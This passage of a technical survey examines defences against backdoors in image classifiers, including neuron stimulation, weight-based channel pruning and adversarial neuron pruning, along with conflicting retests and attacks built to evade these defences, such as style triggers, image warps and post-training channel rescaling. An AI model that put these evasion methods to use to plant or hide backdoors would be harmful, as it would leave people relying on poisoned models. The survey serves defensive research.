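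The peak appears at every value of β. In a model without a backdoor, a high output for "car" requires suitable values of both neurons, so a plot of the output against α and β shows a hill in one place. In the backdoored model, a ridge runs across the whole plot where α is about 70, because the trigger has to work on every image and therefore at every value of β. A defender can start from any image and cross the ridge by varying α, which is why Liu and colleagues ask for only one clean image per label.

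### Straight segments and sampling

With ReLU, every response curve consists of straight segments joined at corners. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum in which only α's activation, x, varies. That sum is a straight line in x, and ReLU replaces the part below zero with a flat segment. Suppose two neurons in the next layer compute

γ(x) = max(0, x − 60) and θ(x) = max(0, x − 70),

and a neuron one layer further on computes

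κ(x) = max(0, γ(x) − 2θ(x)).

Then κ is zero until x reaches 60, rises to 10 at x = 70, falls back to zero at x = 80 and stays there. If the output for "car" is 0.1 + 0.11·κ, it equals 0.1 at x = 20 and 1.2 at x = 70, as in the example. The corners at 60 and 70 come from γ and θ, and the ReLU in κ adds a third at 80.

In principle, a defender could calculate all the corners exactly, layer by layer. But each of the N neurons in a layer can add a corner to every existing segment, so the number of segments can grow by a factor of about N per layer, or as N^k over k layers. With five layers of 100 neurons each, the worst case is about ten billion segments. Real networks have far fewer, but the exact calculation still took Liu and colleagues hours on a complex model such as a ResNet, a common type of deep image network.

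They therefore sample the curve, starting from the recorded activation and moving outward in both directions until the curves of all labels become straight lines. Where three neighbouring samples do not lie roughly on a line, they add more samples in between. They also shift the sample points from label to label, because a spike that falls between the samples on one label's curve may coincide with a visible bend in another's. The sampling could still miss a narrow enough spike.

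Even with sampling, ABS has to test every neuron. The tests took 35 seconds for a small CIFAR-10 network and five hours for a face recognition model with millions of neurons. The rest of the scan took 80 seconds for the first and five minutes for the second.

### Choosing the candidates

For each neuron and label, ABS measures how far the peak of the response curve rises above the label's original output on each image from another class, and keeps the smallest rise. It uses the smallest because a neuron that carries a backdoor should raise the target label's output on every image, whereas an ordinary neuron may do so on only some. ABS then ranks the neurons by the gap between their largest and second-largest values across labels.

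Suppose a neuron lifts "car" by 1.1, 0.9 and 1.3 on three images, and "truck" by 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5. Its lift for each label is the smallest of these values, 0.9 for "car" and 0.2 for "truck", so the gap is 0.7. A neuron that responds to wheels might have lifts of 1.5 for "car" and 1.4 for "truck". Its best lift is larger, but its gap is only 0.1, so it ranks lower. Liu and colleagues show a similar case in a real CIFAR-10 model, where an ordinary neuron raised two labels by about the same amount. By default, the ten neurons with the largest gaps go on to the next step.

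### Reconstructing a trigger for each candidate

Response curves can be misleading because ABS sets a neuron's activation directly, to values that may not occur with any image. In a model for handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues found an ordinary neuron whose curve looked much like that of a neuron carrying the backdoor. They ran all their images through the model, including those with the trigger. The ordinary neuron's activation never exceeded 1.8, where its curve had not yet risen, while the backdoor neuron's reached 10.4.

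Ordinary neurons are also hard to activate independently. Several of them respond to the same parts of an image, so a change that activates one usually changes the others too, and the rise on the response curve may never appear. A neuron that carries a backdoor should be easier to isolate, because the trigger has to work whatever else is in the image.

ABS tests this by trying to reconstruct a trigger for each candidate. It uses a mask and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does, but minimises a different loss:

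w₁ · (change in the layer's other neurons) − w₂ · (activation of the candidate) + w₃ · (size of the mask) − w₄ · (similarity to the original image).

The weights w₁ to w₄ balance the four aims, and a large penalty applies if the mask exceeds a maximum size. The loss does not include the target label. After the search, ABS separately tests whether the trigger changes the classification of images that it did not use in the search. In the version that Liu later released for the TrojAI competition, the search also optimizes directly for a higher target label output.

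A mask and a pattern cannot describe an image filter, which changes every pixel by an amount that depends on the picture. Liu and colleagues tested two Instagram filters as triggers, Nashville, which makes a photograph yellowish and increases the contrast, and Gotham, which turns it black and white with a bluish tint. For such triggers, ABS calculates each new pixel as a weighted combination of the original image and the maximum, minimum and average values in a small window around the pixel, and searches for the weights. The similarity term keeps the result close to the original picture. This method works for filters that a single layer of calculation can imitate, and Liu and colleagues left more complex transformations to future work.

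### Results on 321 models

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 models with backdoors and 144 clean ones. They trained 170 of the backdoored models themselves, using nine triggers: five coloured patches, two faint patterns spread over the image, and the two filters. The other seven came from earlier papers, including *BadNets* and *Neural Cleanse*. Each model's score is the attack success rate of its best reconstructed trigger on clean images.

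| Dataset | Clean models | Highest score of a clean model | Backdoored models | Lowest score for any trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 | 80% | 92 | 90% |
| German traffic signs | 60 | 65% | 70 | 93% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 20% | 9 | 90% |
| VGG-Face (faces) | 1 | 10% | 2 | 100% |
| Age recognition | 1 | 38% | 1 | 100% |
| US traffic signs | 1 | 5% | 3 | 77% |

Within each dataset, the backdoored models scored higher than the clean ones, but no single threshold works across all the datasets. The lowest score for a backdoored model was 77%, for a bomb sticker on US traffic signs, while some clean CIFAR-10 models reached 80%. The margin on CIFAR-10 is also small, and with only ten images, one per label, a single image can change a model's score by ten percentage points.

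The high scores of clean models come from natural triggers. For two clean CIFAR-10 models, ABS reconstructed antlers for the label "deer", as Neural Cleanse had done, because most deer in the dataset have them. Testing neurons individually does not solve this problem, since a neuron that responds to antlers can behave much like one that responds to a yellow rectangle.

ABS flags a model if its best score is an outlier compared with the scores of 100 random neurons in the same model. Liu and colleagues report the scores rather than which models were flagged, because flagging depends on further settings. They compare "detection rates" of 90% to 100% for ABS with those of Neural Cleanse, but the ABS rates are average scores, whereas the Neural Cleanse rates are the share of backdoored models it detected. The two are therefore not directly comparable.

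Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 models that strangers had posted online, 15 that estimated a person's age and 15 that estimated gender. One age model stood out with a score of 88%, while the next highest was 57%. Its reconstructed trigger made it assign 88.1% of 1,000 test images to the age group 25 to 32. The highest score for a gender model was 86%, but others reached 83%, so it stood out much less. They call the age model "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty", but they could not find out whether anyone had planted a backdoor in it.

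### Trigger size and false alarms

The claim by Liu and colleagues that ABS is insensitive to trigger size holds only if the defender allows a large enough mask. In most of their tests, the trigger and the largest permitted mask each covered about 6% of the image. When they kept that limit and enlarged the trigger on CIFAR-10, the score stayed at 100% for triggers of up to 10% of the image but fell to between 33% and 58% for triggers of 14% or more. When the limit was at least as large as the trigger, the score was always 85% or higher.

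A high limit, however, also leaves room for natural triggers. *EX-RAY*, from the same group, measured this on clean models from the second round of TrojAI. With a limit of 3,200 pixels, again about 6% of the image, ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. With a limit of 900 pixels, it still flagged 218 and found 254 of the 276 backdoors with a polygon as the trigger. Many classes in these models are much more alike than those in CIFAR-10. In one clean model, two signs were blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the centre, and ABS reconstructed that symbol as a trigger.

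The number of clean images also matters. In the fourth round of TrojAI, participants received only two to five clean images, down from 10 to 20 in the previous two rounds. ABS flagged 355 of the 504 clean models in a test with polygon triggers. *EX-RAY* attributes this to the shortage of images, which also affects Neural Cleanse. On the competition's own test models, ABS had an AUC of 0.549 in that round, little better than guessing. Adding the check for natural features raised it to 0.902. In the second round, the check cut the number of clean models flagged from 218 to 19, but also the number of polygon backdoors found from 254 to 198.

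### Triggers that work on only one class

Liu and colleagues state that ABS relies on two assumptions, one of which is that the trigger works on images of any class. To test ABS when this assumption fails, they trained a CIFAR-10 model with ten triggers, each of which made the model misclassify images of only one class as the next (airplanes as "car", cars as "bird", and so on).

ABS needed five additional images per label for this test, because a trigger for airplanes has no effect on pictures of anything else. It found nine of the ten triggers with a score of 100% and missed the one that turned horses into ships, which scored 17%. But "deer" also scored 100% in a clean model. A false trigger is easier to find in this setting because it has to fool the model on only one class, and some classes are already close to each other. ABS can often find such backdoors, but a high score is weak evidence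 that a model has one.

### When one neuron is not enough

The other assumption is that a single neuron can raise the target label's output far enough. The models that Liu and colleagues tested met this condition easily. On average, between two and eight of the ten candidate neurons, depending on the dataset and network, led to a trigger about as good as the best one. In 15 CIFAR-10 models with patch triggers, they also reconstructed triggers from all of these neurons together. These triggers looked no better than those from a single neuron, and both kinds worked on nearly all images.

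To make the single-neuron condition harder to meet, Liu and colleagues designed three adaptive attacks that trained the model to keep each neuron's activations inconspicuous, so that several neurons would have to act together. The triggers still worked on every image. ABS detected all of the resulting models, but it had to reconstruct triggers for the top 40 candidate neurons instead of the top ten. Pushing the attacks harder generally reduced clean accuracy, and Liu and colleagues stopped once the loss exceeded 3 percentage points. The results show that the single-neuron shortcut can persist when an attacker makes some effort to remove it, but they don't show that it always will.

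Testing groups of neurons would relax the assumption, and Liu and colleagues note that this would require few changes to the program. But the search quickly becomes impractical without a way to guess which neurons work together. A layer with 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and for each pair ABS would have to examine a surface instead of a curve.

A year later, a group that included three of ABS's inventors published a stronger attack, known as DFST. In *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) used an image style, such as the light of a sunset, as the trigger and trained the model not to rely on simple features that individual neurons represent. The attack violates the single-neuron assumption, and its trigger is too complex for ABS's filter search.

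They tested it on nine models for small photographs, traffic signs, faces and ImageNet pictures. ABS detected five of the nine when they planted the sunset trigger by ordinary poisoning, and none when they used the full attack. After the initial poisoning, attack success rates were between 85% and nearly 100%, and clean accuracy had fallen by at most 2.5 percentage points. Both changed little in the six models they followed through the rest of the attack.

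The five early detections help explain the later failures. A model trained by ordinary poisoning does not have to learn the whole sunset style. One of the five detected models had learned only to react to a purplish tint, which is simple enough for ABS to reconstruct as a filter. ABS had thus found a shortcut easier than the real trigger, much as Neural Cleanse found patches smaller than the attacker's. The full attack removed such shortcuts. ABS missed four models from the start, including all three with high-resolution images, which suggests that a complex trigger can sometimes evade it on its own.

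ABS's filter search cannot express a sunset, but Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence that a more flexible search would not fix ABS, because its single-neuron assumption also fails. During the attack, they tried to reconstruct the trigger from one affected neuron at a time, using a small neural network that can represent far more complex changes than ABS's filter. In a traffic-sign model, the number of neurons that responded strongly to the trigger fell as the attack progressed, and the number from which they could reconstruct a working trigger fell faster. They conclude that the remaining neurons represent the trigger in combination, so optimising any one of them no longer recovers it.

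### Later replies

One response, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022), is to search for a group of neurons whose joint activations produce the target label, and for a change to the image that causes those activations. Optimisation selects the group, so the defender does not have to try every combination.

They compared this method, FeatureRE, with ABS on CIFAR-10, using 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each attack. ABS flagged none of the clean models, but it missed 2 of the 20 backdoors with a fixed patch, 7 with an image filter, 9 with WaNet, which warps the image slightly, and 17 with a trigger that changes from image to image. FeatureRE missed 0, 2, 2 and 1 respectively, and wrongly flagged one clean model in each test. ABS's single-neuron search did worst where the trigger had no fixed form, although none of these attacks was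 designed to defeat it. An adaptive attack by its own inventors reduced FeatureRE's accuracy to 65%.

*BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023), a direct reply to DFST, argues that a search like ABS works only if the defender already knows roughly what kind of trigger to look for. In tests with equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, the patch version of ABS achieved 0.93 on patches that work on every class, but 0.68 on the Instagram filter Nashville and 0.65 on WaNet. The filter version achieved 0.90 on Nashville but only 0.60 on Toaster, another Instagram filter, which its single layer of calculation imitates less well.

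BEAGLE learns the type of trigger from examples. Given about ten images that contain a trigger, it separates each into a clean picture and a trigger, works out what kind of change the attacker made, and adapts existing searches to look for the same kind of change in other models. The adapted searches reached an accuracy of about 0.9 on ten types of attack, including DFST. The images can come from a different model than the one being tested, but someone has to catch the attack in use before a customer can scan for it.

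## Channel-Lipschitzness-based pruning, a test of the weights alone

Channel-Lipschitzness-based pruning (CLP), which Zheng and colleagues published in 2022, uses a model's weights to estimate how strongly each channel could respond to a change in the input, then disables the channels with abnormally high estimates. It needs no images and never runs the model, whereas artificial brain stimulation needs clean images and can take hours on a large model.

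### How sensitive a channel can be

Before applying its non-linear function, a layer computes W·a + b from the activations a of the layer before. If a changes by d, the constants b cancel out and the result changes by W·d. The spectral norm σ(W) is the largest factor by which the matrix W can lengthen any such change:

σ(W) = the maximum of ‖W·d‖ / ‖d‖ over all d other than zero.

ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so it has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and cannot lengthen the change any further.

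A change in the image passes through the layers one after another, and each layer can multiply its length by at most that layer's spectral norm. Channel k in layer l then applies its own weights w_k, which can multiply the length by at most ‖w_k‖. This gives

Lipschitz constant of channel k ≤ ‖w_k‖ · σ(W_(l−1)) · … · σ(W_1).

The right-hand side is the channel Lipschitz bound.

Suppose a network has two inputs, and its first layer doubles the first input and leaves the second unchanged. The spectral norm of this layer is 2. A channel in the second layer with weights (3, 4) has norm 5, so the upper bound on its Lipschitz constant is 2 × 5 = 10. Its actual Lipschitz constant is √(6² + 4²), or about 7.2. The bound is too high because it is exact only when the channel is most sensitive in the direction that the first layer stretches most.

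The bounds can even put channels in the wrong order. In the same network, a channel with weights (2, 0) has a Lipschitz constant of 4 and a bound of 4, while one with weights (0, 3) has a constant of 3 and a bound of 6.

### From the bound to a score

CLP compares each channel only with others in its layer. These channels share the same earlier layers, so the product of those layers' spectral norms multiplies every bound, the average bound and the spread of the bounds by the same factor. It therefore has no effect on which channels stand out. Zheng and colleagues leave it out and compare only the norms of the channels' own weights, so in practice the method looks for channels with large weights.

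In a convolutional layer, even that norm takes a lot of computation to calculate exactly. A filter that covers 3×3 pixels and takes 64 input channels has only 576 weights, but it applies them at every position in the image. For a 32×32 image, the full matrix for this one channel has 1,024 rows and 65,536 columns. Zheng and colleagues instead arrange the 576 weights in a matrix with 64 rows and 9 columns, and use that matrix's spectral norm.

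The approximation can be far off. For example, a 3×3 filter of ones with a single input channel has a reshaped matrix of norm 3. But on a uniformly bright area the filter adds nine equal numbers, so its exact norm on a large picture is close to 9. A filter with a 3 in the centre and zeros elsewhere also scores 3, which is exact. Two channels can therefore have the same score even though one is about three times as sensitive, and the score is no longer strictly an upper bound.

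Most modern image networks also apply batch normalisation after each convolution. It subtracts a stored mean m from the channel's output z, divides by a stored standard deviation s, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

γ · (z − m) / s + β.

After training, m and s are fixed, so normalisation is a multiplication and an addition. CLP treats the convolution and the normalisation as a single layer in which the channel's weights are multiplied by γ/s. A filter with norm 1, a γ of 2 and an s of 0.5 counts as having norm 4. The filter's own norm would mean little, because doubling the filter during training also doubles s and leaves the result unchanged. For a given filter and γ, the score is higher when the channel varies less over the training images. This may be true of a channel that responds to a trigger, but also of one that responds to a rare natural feature.

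### Comparing the score with a real trigger

To find out whether high scores point to the right channels, Zheng and colleagues define the trigger-activated change. If F_k(x) is the output of channel k for an image x, and T(x) is the same image with the trigger, the trigger-activated change is the average of

‖F_k(x) − F_k(T(x))‖

over a set of test images. Only someone who has the trigger can compute it, so it is a research tool and not a defence.

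A channel's Lipschitz constant limits how much a trigger can change its output. If a trigger moves each image by a distance of 2 and a channel's output changes by 12, the channel's Lipschitz constant must be at least 6. But the bound can be too loose to be informative. For ten layers with a spectral norm of 3 each, the product is 59,049, and almost any channel could satisfy such a bound whether or not it responds to the trigger. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that the channels most affected by the trigger have the largest weights.

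The evidence for this comes from a ResNet-18 that Zheng and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a *BadNets* trigger. They plotted the bound against the trigger-activated change for every layer and reported a strong correlation, but gave no coefficient. In some layers, a few channels changed far more than the rest when the trigger was present, and most of these also had abnormally high bounds.

The correlation comes from one model with one kind of trigger, and some of it results from the scale of the weights. Multiplying a channel's weights by ten multiplies both its bound and its trigger-activated change by ten, whatever the channel detects. Channels with generally large outputs would therefore tend to score high on both measures even if none specialised in the trigger. Dividing the trigger's effect by the channel's normal variation from image to image would be more informative.

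Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* that the scores used by existing methods, including CLP, often match the trigger-activated change poorly, and that this is why the methods fail to remove some backdoors.

### The pruning rule

CLP calculates the mean and the standard deviation of the scores in each layer, and disables every channel whose score exceeds

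mean + u · standard deviation.

The number u is the method's only setting. Suppose a layer has fifteen channels with norm 1 and one with norm 3. The mean is 18/16, or 1.125, and the standard deviation is about 0.484. With u = 3, the threshold is 1.125 + 3 × 0.484, or about 2.58, so CLP disables only the channel with norm 3.

Unlike the median in Neural Cleanse, this threshold is sensitive to extreme values. If two of the sixteen channels had norm 3, the threshold would rise to 3.23 and neither would be pruned.

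### Results on seven attacks

Zheng and colleagues tested CLP against seven attacks, using ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. With u = 3, the average attack success rate fell from 98.72% to 2.81%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.67 percentage points. The calculation took 2.87 seconds on a CPU, while the four competing methods needed between 12 and 26 seconds on a GPU.

The most persistent backdoor, whose trigger changes from image to image, still worked on 9.88% of images after pruning. In another model, a patch made the network assign images of each class to the next class, so every label was a target. CLP compares channels instead of labels, so this does not hinder it, and it reduced the attack success rate from 93.89% to 1.06%.

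The competing methods each had 500 clean images, and the best reduced the average attack success rate to 4.30%. This comparison may be unreliable, because the published figures for two of the competitors match to two decimal places on three of the seven attacks, which looks like a copying error.

CLP had a larger lead on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. It reduced the average attack success rate from 97.47% to 1.89% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.04 points. The best competitor, which used 1,000 clean images, reduced the average attack success rate to 17.62%. On this dataset, however, Zheng and colleagues set u to 5.

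The right value of u depends on the attack and the network. As Zheng and colleagues lowered u, the attack success rate usually dropped sharply before clean accuracy began to fall, leaving a range of values that worked. For an attack that blends a second image into the picture, values from 3 to 5 worked. The range was narrowest for a clean-label attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to training images that already belong to the target class. If u is much too low, pruning damages the network so badly that it may assign every image to the target label.

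The best value for VGG-16, an older image network, was about 9, which did not work on other architectures. Zheng and colleagues generally recommend a value between 3 and 4. A defender who has neither labelled images nor the trigger cannot check whether a value in that range suits a particular model.

### Disturbing neurons instead of measuring weights

One of the competing methods was adversarial neuron pruning, which Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, had introduced a year earlier. It also looks for sensitive neurons, but it measures how the network's output responds when the neurons themselves change. Wu and Wang multiply each neuron's weights w and constant b by factors close to 1, so that its activation becomes

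φ((1 + δ) · w·a + (1 + ξ) · b).

Wu and Wang limit δ and ξ to a small range and search for the values, across all neurons at once, that cause the most errors on clean images. They did this for one clean ResNet-18 model and two with backdoors. Within the same range, the backdoored models made more errors and assigned most of the misclassified images to the target label, although none of the images contained a trigger. Wu and Wang attribute this to neurons that are nearly inactive on clean images and become active when the disturbance increases their output.

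To choose which neurons to prune, they give each one a mask between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. They adjust the masks to keep the network accurate on clean images, both as it is and under the worst disturbance, and then disable the neurons with the smallest masks. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so there are few masks to adjust, and 500 clean images were enough. In tests with six attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.59% to 1.15%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.47 points.

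A backdoor needs channels that respond to the trigger and whose response changes the label. CLP estimates how strongly a channel can respond to the input, while adversarial neuron pruning measures how strongly the label depends on the neuron. Zheng and colleagues argue that CLP's measure comes closer to the essence of a backdoor. But CLP cannot detect when a channel that responds strongly to the input has little influence on the output, and may disable such a channel for no benefit.

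Adversarial neuron pruning depends on having enough clean images. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 288 combinations of attack, network, dataset and poisoning rate. The median attack success rate after pruning was 16.7% with 100 clean images per class, 25.2% with ten per class, and 51.4% with two per class.

### Three retests with conflicting results

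In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu and Koffas tested CLP on twelve existing attacks before testing it on their own. On CIFAR-10, CLP reduced the success rate of nine of the twelve to below 10%. The success rate of DFST, the sunset-style attack that artificial brain stimulation had missed in all nine models, fell from 100% to 3.53%. A backdoor that no single-neuron search can find may therefore still leave some channels with unusually large weights.

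The other three attacks still worked, the *BadNets* patch on 49.02% of images, Narcissus on 97.82% and Adap-blend on 99.62%. Narcissus is a clean-label attack whose trigger imitates features of the target class. Adap-blend blends a second image into the picture but leaves some of the training images that contain the trigger with their correct labels. Both appeared in 2023, and Zheng and colleagues tested neither, so their success shows the limits of the original test without contradicting it.

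The result for *BadNets* does contradict it, because Zheng and colleagues had measured 1.38%. Iwahana and colleagues also retested CLP, as did Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*. The table shows attack success rates after pruning for the four CIFAR-10 attacks that all four groups tested.

| Attack | Zheng and colleagues | Xu and Koffas | Iwahana and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
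|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (*BadNets*) | 1.38% | 49.02% | 33.10% | 12.4% |
| Blended image | 1.90% | 0.54% | 30.46% | 76.3% |
| Slight warp (WaNet) | 0.56% | 2.12% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Trigger that varies with the image | 9.88% | 0.74% | 7.39% | 4.5% |
| Share of training images poisoned | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |

The retests' results differ from each other as much as from the original results. The differences are even larger on German traffic signs, where Xu and Koffas found that the patch worked on 0.47% of images after pruning, while Iwahana and colleagues measured 92.98% with the same type of network.

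A lower poisoning rate is unlikely to be the main reason. When Zheng and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training images instead of 10%, the patch worked on only 6.42% of images after pruning. Differences in training may matter more, since Xu and Koffas used a different schedule. But Iwahana and colleagues trained the same type of network with a schedule and poisoning rate close to the original, and they also got a much worse result for the patch. The blended attacks are harder to compare because the groups did not all blend in the same image. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

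The pruning rule probably contributes to the instability. It completely removes a channel 3.1 standard deviations above the mean but leaves one at 2.9 untouched. If a backdoor depends on a few channels near the threshold, a small difference in training could determine whether the backdoor survives. All three retests also came from groups presenting their own attack or defence, who had little reason to look for the best value of u.

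CLP may have done poorly on ImageNet200, a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes, because u was set to the wrong value. Xu and Koffas used CLP's default settings on InceptionNeXt, a much newer type of network than any in the original tests. After pruning, WaNet still worked on 99.78% of images, and an attack whose trigger varies with the image worked on 84.49%. Clean accuracy in the WaNet model fell from 81.24% to 77.18%, so CLP had disabled useful channels and left the backdoor intact.

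Iwahana and colleagues encountered the opposite problem on Tiny ImageNet. CLP reduced the average attack success rate to 1.84%, but clean accuracy fell from 62.16% to 52.56%, and in the model with the patch it fell to 35.09%. One would expect this if u were too low.

In the 2026 retest of eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, an average of 34.6% of triggered images were still classified as the target label after pruning. Xu and colleagues suggest that methods like CLP fail against advanced attacks whose triggers adapt to the image. Their results only partly support this, because CLP cut the success rate of three of the four attacks in that category to below 5%. It failed against a faint wave pattern added only to images of the target class, which still worked 93.5% of the time. A later refinement of CLP lowered the average to 28.8%.

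Xu and Koffas also disabled channels according to their actual trigger-activated change, which they could compute because they had the triggers. For each of ten older attacks, some threshold removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. Since there were only twelve attacks in total, at least one of the three that survived CLP must be among these ten. In such a case, a small group of channels carried the backdoor, but CLP could not identify them from their weights. Even this ideal pruning fails against Grond, Xu and Koffas's own attack, which spreads the backdoor over many channels.

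### The same function with different scores

A more basic objection is that the score belongs to the weights and not to the function that the network computes. For any positive number c,

ReLU(c · z) = c · ReLU(z).

Dividing a channel's weights and constant by 3 therefore divides its activation by 3. Multiplying the next layer's weights for that channel by 3 cancels the change exactly. The network then gives the same output for every input, so its clean accuracy and backdoor are unchanged.

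In the layer with sixteen channels, this would reduce the norm of the last channel from 3 to 1, and CLP would find nothing to prune. The factor of 3 reappears in the next layer, but if each channel there has sixteen weights of 0.25, all their norms rise from 1 to about 1.22, and none stands out. Conversely, tripling the weights of a harmless channel could cause CLP to disable it. Two networks that behave identically can therefore behave differently after pruning.

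Batch normalisation does not prevent this, because γ and β can absorb the factor. In a ResNet, channels whose outputs are later added together must change by the same factor, but the other channels remain free.

The channel's true Lipschitz constant and its trigger-activated change also shrink by a factor of 3, so a more accurate bound would not solve the problem. Comparing these quantities across channels is a little like comparing lengths in different units. Adversarial neuron pruning doesn't have this weakness because it changes each neuron by a percentage. A 10% change has the same effect on the output before and after rescaling. Rescaling also leaves the Lipschitz constant of the whole network unchanged, because that constant depends only on the function the network computes.

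CLP can still be useful against data poisoning if ordinary training tends to give large weights to the channels that respond to a trigger. However, a supplier can rescale the channels after training without reducing accuracy or attack success.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Neural Cleanse and artificial brain stimulation report whether the model appears to have a backdoor, along with a suspected target label and a reconstructed trigger, whereas CLP only outputs a modified model. CLP will usually prune some channels even if there is no backdoor. If the scores in each layer were normally distributed, about 0.13% would be more than three standard deviations above the mean, which is six or seven of the 4,810 neurons that Wu and Wang count in ResNet-18. Pruned channels are therefore not evidence that the supplier inserted a backdoor.

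This may not matter to a customer who only wants a safer model. Pruning every downloaded model as a precaution would take seconds, and in the original tests it lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less.

The pruning calculation needs no data, but a customer without data cannot tell whether the pruning worked. Measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger, and measuring clean accuracy requires labelled images. When Iwahana and colleagues pruned their CIFAR-10 model with the WaNet backdoor, clean accuracy fell to 10.23%, about the level of random guessing, and the model assigned every triggered image to the target label. A few labelled images would have been enough to reveal the damage.

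A model can still misclassify triggered images after a backdoor has been successfully removed. If it used to classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign and now classifies it as a warning sign, the attack success rate falls although the answer is still wrong. Dunnett and colleagues measured this separately on a scale where 0 means full recovery of the correct labels. For adversarial neuron pruning with 100 clean images per class, the median was 56.9, so many triggered images remained misclassified even where the attack had largely stopped working. Zheng and colleagues report only clean accuracy and the attack success rate for CLP, so their results don't show how often it restores the correct label.

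## Large, partial and feature-space triggers, and the searches built to find them

Neural Cleanse and most of its successors search for one small pixel pattern that sends images of every class to the same label, but a backdoor can work without such a pattern. Neural Cleanse already reports that its search struggles with large patches and with triggers for many labels at once, though it expects people to notice a large patch. Later attacks use triggers that people rarely notice and that no fixed pattern can reproduce, or triggers that work on only some images.

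### A warp that changes every image differently

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight distortion of the image as the trigger. Each pixel in the new image takes its colour from a nearby point in the original, set by a fixed map. The map is the same for every image, but the resulting pixel changes depend on the image. For example, a map that shifts everything by half a pixel replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its right-hand neighbour. It turns a row with brightness 10, 10, 10, 90, 90, 90 into 10, 10, 50, 90, 90, 90, so only the third pixel changes, by +40. If the row ran from 90 down to 10 instead, that pixel would change by −40, and a uniform row would not change at all.

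Neural Cleanse blends fixed colours into fixed places, so no mask and pattern can imitate the warp on all images. It can still find the backdoor if a simpler pattern also activates it. This happened when Nguyen and Tran first trained their models, using ordinary poisoning. The attack worked, but Neural Cleanse detected it, and the reconstructed triggers were a few scattered points. The models had learned small traces that warping leaves in individual pixels rather than the warp itself.

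Nguyen and Tran then trained the models to respond to the chosen warp and ignore similar ones. The anomaly index was now below 2 on all four datasets, and on two of them it was lower than for a clean model. For the label "airplane" in CIFAR-10, the reconstructed trigger resembled the large, airplane-like shape that Neural Cleanse had produced for a clean model. The attack success rate was between 98.8% and 99.9%.

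The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* suggests why the extra training helped. GRASP, a study of why gradient searches find triggers, found that a backdoored model's output often changes little around an input that already has the trigger. Rough approximations of the trigger then work too, so gradient descent has a wider region to find. This is compatible with the shortcut assumption, which concerns the step from a clean image to a triggered one. A model that ignores every warp except one probably has a much narrower region around its trigger. With other random warps, the CIFAR-10 model still classified 93.55% of images correctly.

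People also had trouble detecting the warp. Nguyen and Tran explained the attack to 40 people, then showed them 50 traffic signs, half of them warped. The participants were wrong about 28% of the signs, compared with at most 7.7% for any of four older kinds of trigger.

The evasion is less complete than these results suggest. In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) ran Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 models, and it detected eight of 20 with WaNet backdoors but only two of 20 with Instagram filters as triggers. The filter models came from ordinary poisoning with no attempt at evasion, so the filter alone was apparently enough to defeat a search for a fixed pattern.

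### Separate triggers for separate labels

The anomaly index works best when one label stands out from the rest. The N-to-N attack in *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Ni and colleagues, 2022) gives three labels their own triggers. The attacker hides a short message in the fine structure of the image's red, green or blue channel, and the channel determines the target label. The change is invisible, and the attacker only has to poison training data. On CIFAR-10, the three triggers worked on 93% to 95% of images, and clean accuracy fell by 1.26 percentage points.

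Three target labels out of ten is close to the limit that Neural Cleanse reached in its original tests. The CIFAR-10 model's highest anomaly index was 1.65, against 1.32 for a clean model, so Neural Cleanse did not flag it. It did flag the model for ten Tiny ImageNet classes, but it identified only two of the three target labels, wrongly suspected a fourth label, and reconstructed triggers that looked nothing like the real ones. Xue and colleagues still count this as a success for the attack, because the third trigger remains usable. That is generous, since a customer deciding only whether to accept the model would have rejected it.

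Another experiment by Xue and colleagues suggests that the number of target labels is not the main reason for the evasion. This variant has one target label, and the trigger must be present in all three colours at once. Comparing labels should be easier with only one outlier to find, yet the highest index was only 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 1.52 on Tiny ImageNet. The form of the trigger is a likelier explanation, because where the message is hidden depends on the image. They report a single value for each setting, so the differences between the indices may partly be chance.

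### Triggers that work only in the rain

Neural Cleanse also requires the trigger to work on practically every image. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, remove this condition by making the backdoor depend on a second, harmless feature that has nothing to do with the model's task. A face recognition model might misidentify people who wear sunglasses, but only if they are smiling. Ma and colleagues call this a horizontal class backdoor because the feature cuts across the classes. If T(x) is the image x with the trigger, y its correct label and t the target label, then

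f(T(x)) = t if x has the feature, and f(T(x)) = y if it does not.

In one traffic-sign model, the trigger was a white square and the feature was rain. The square activated the backdoor in 99.2% of rainy images and 0.6% of the others.

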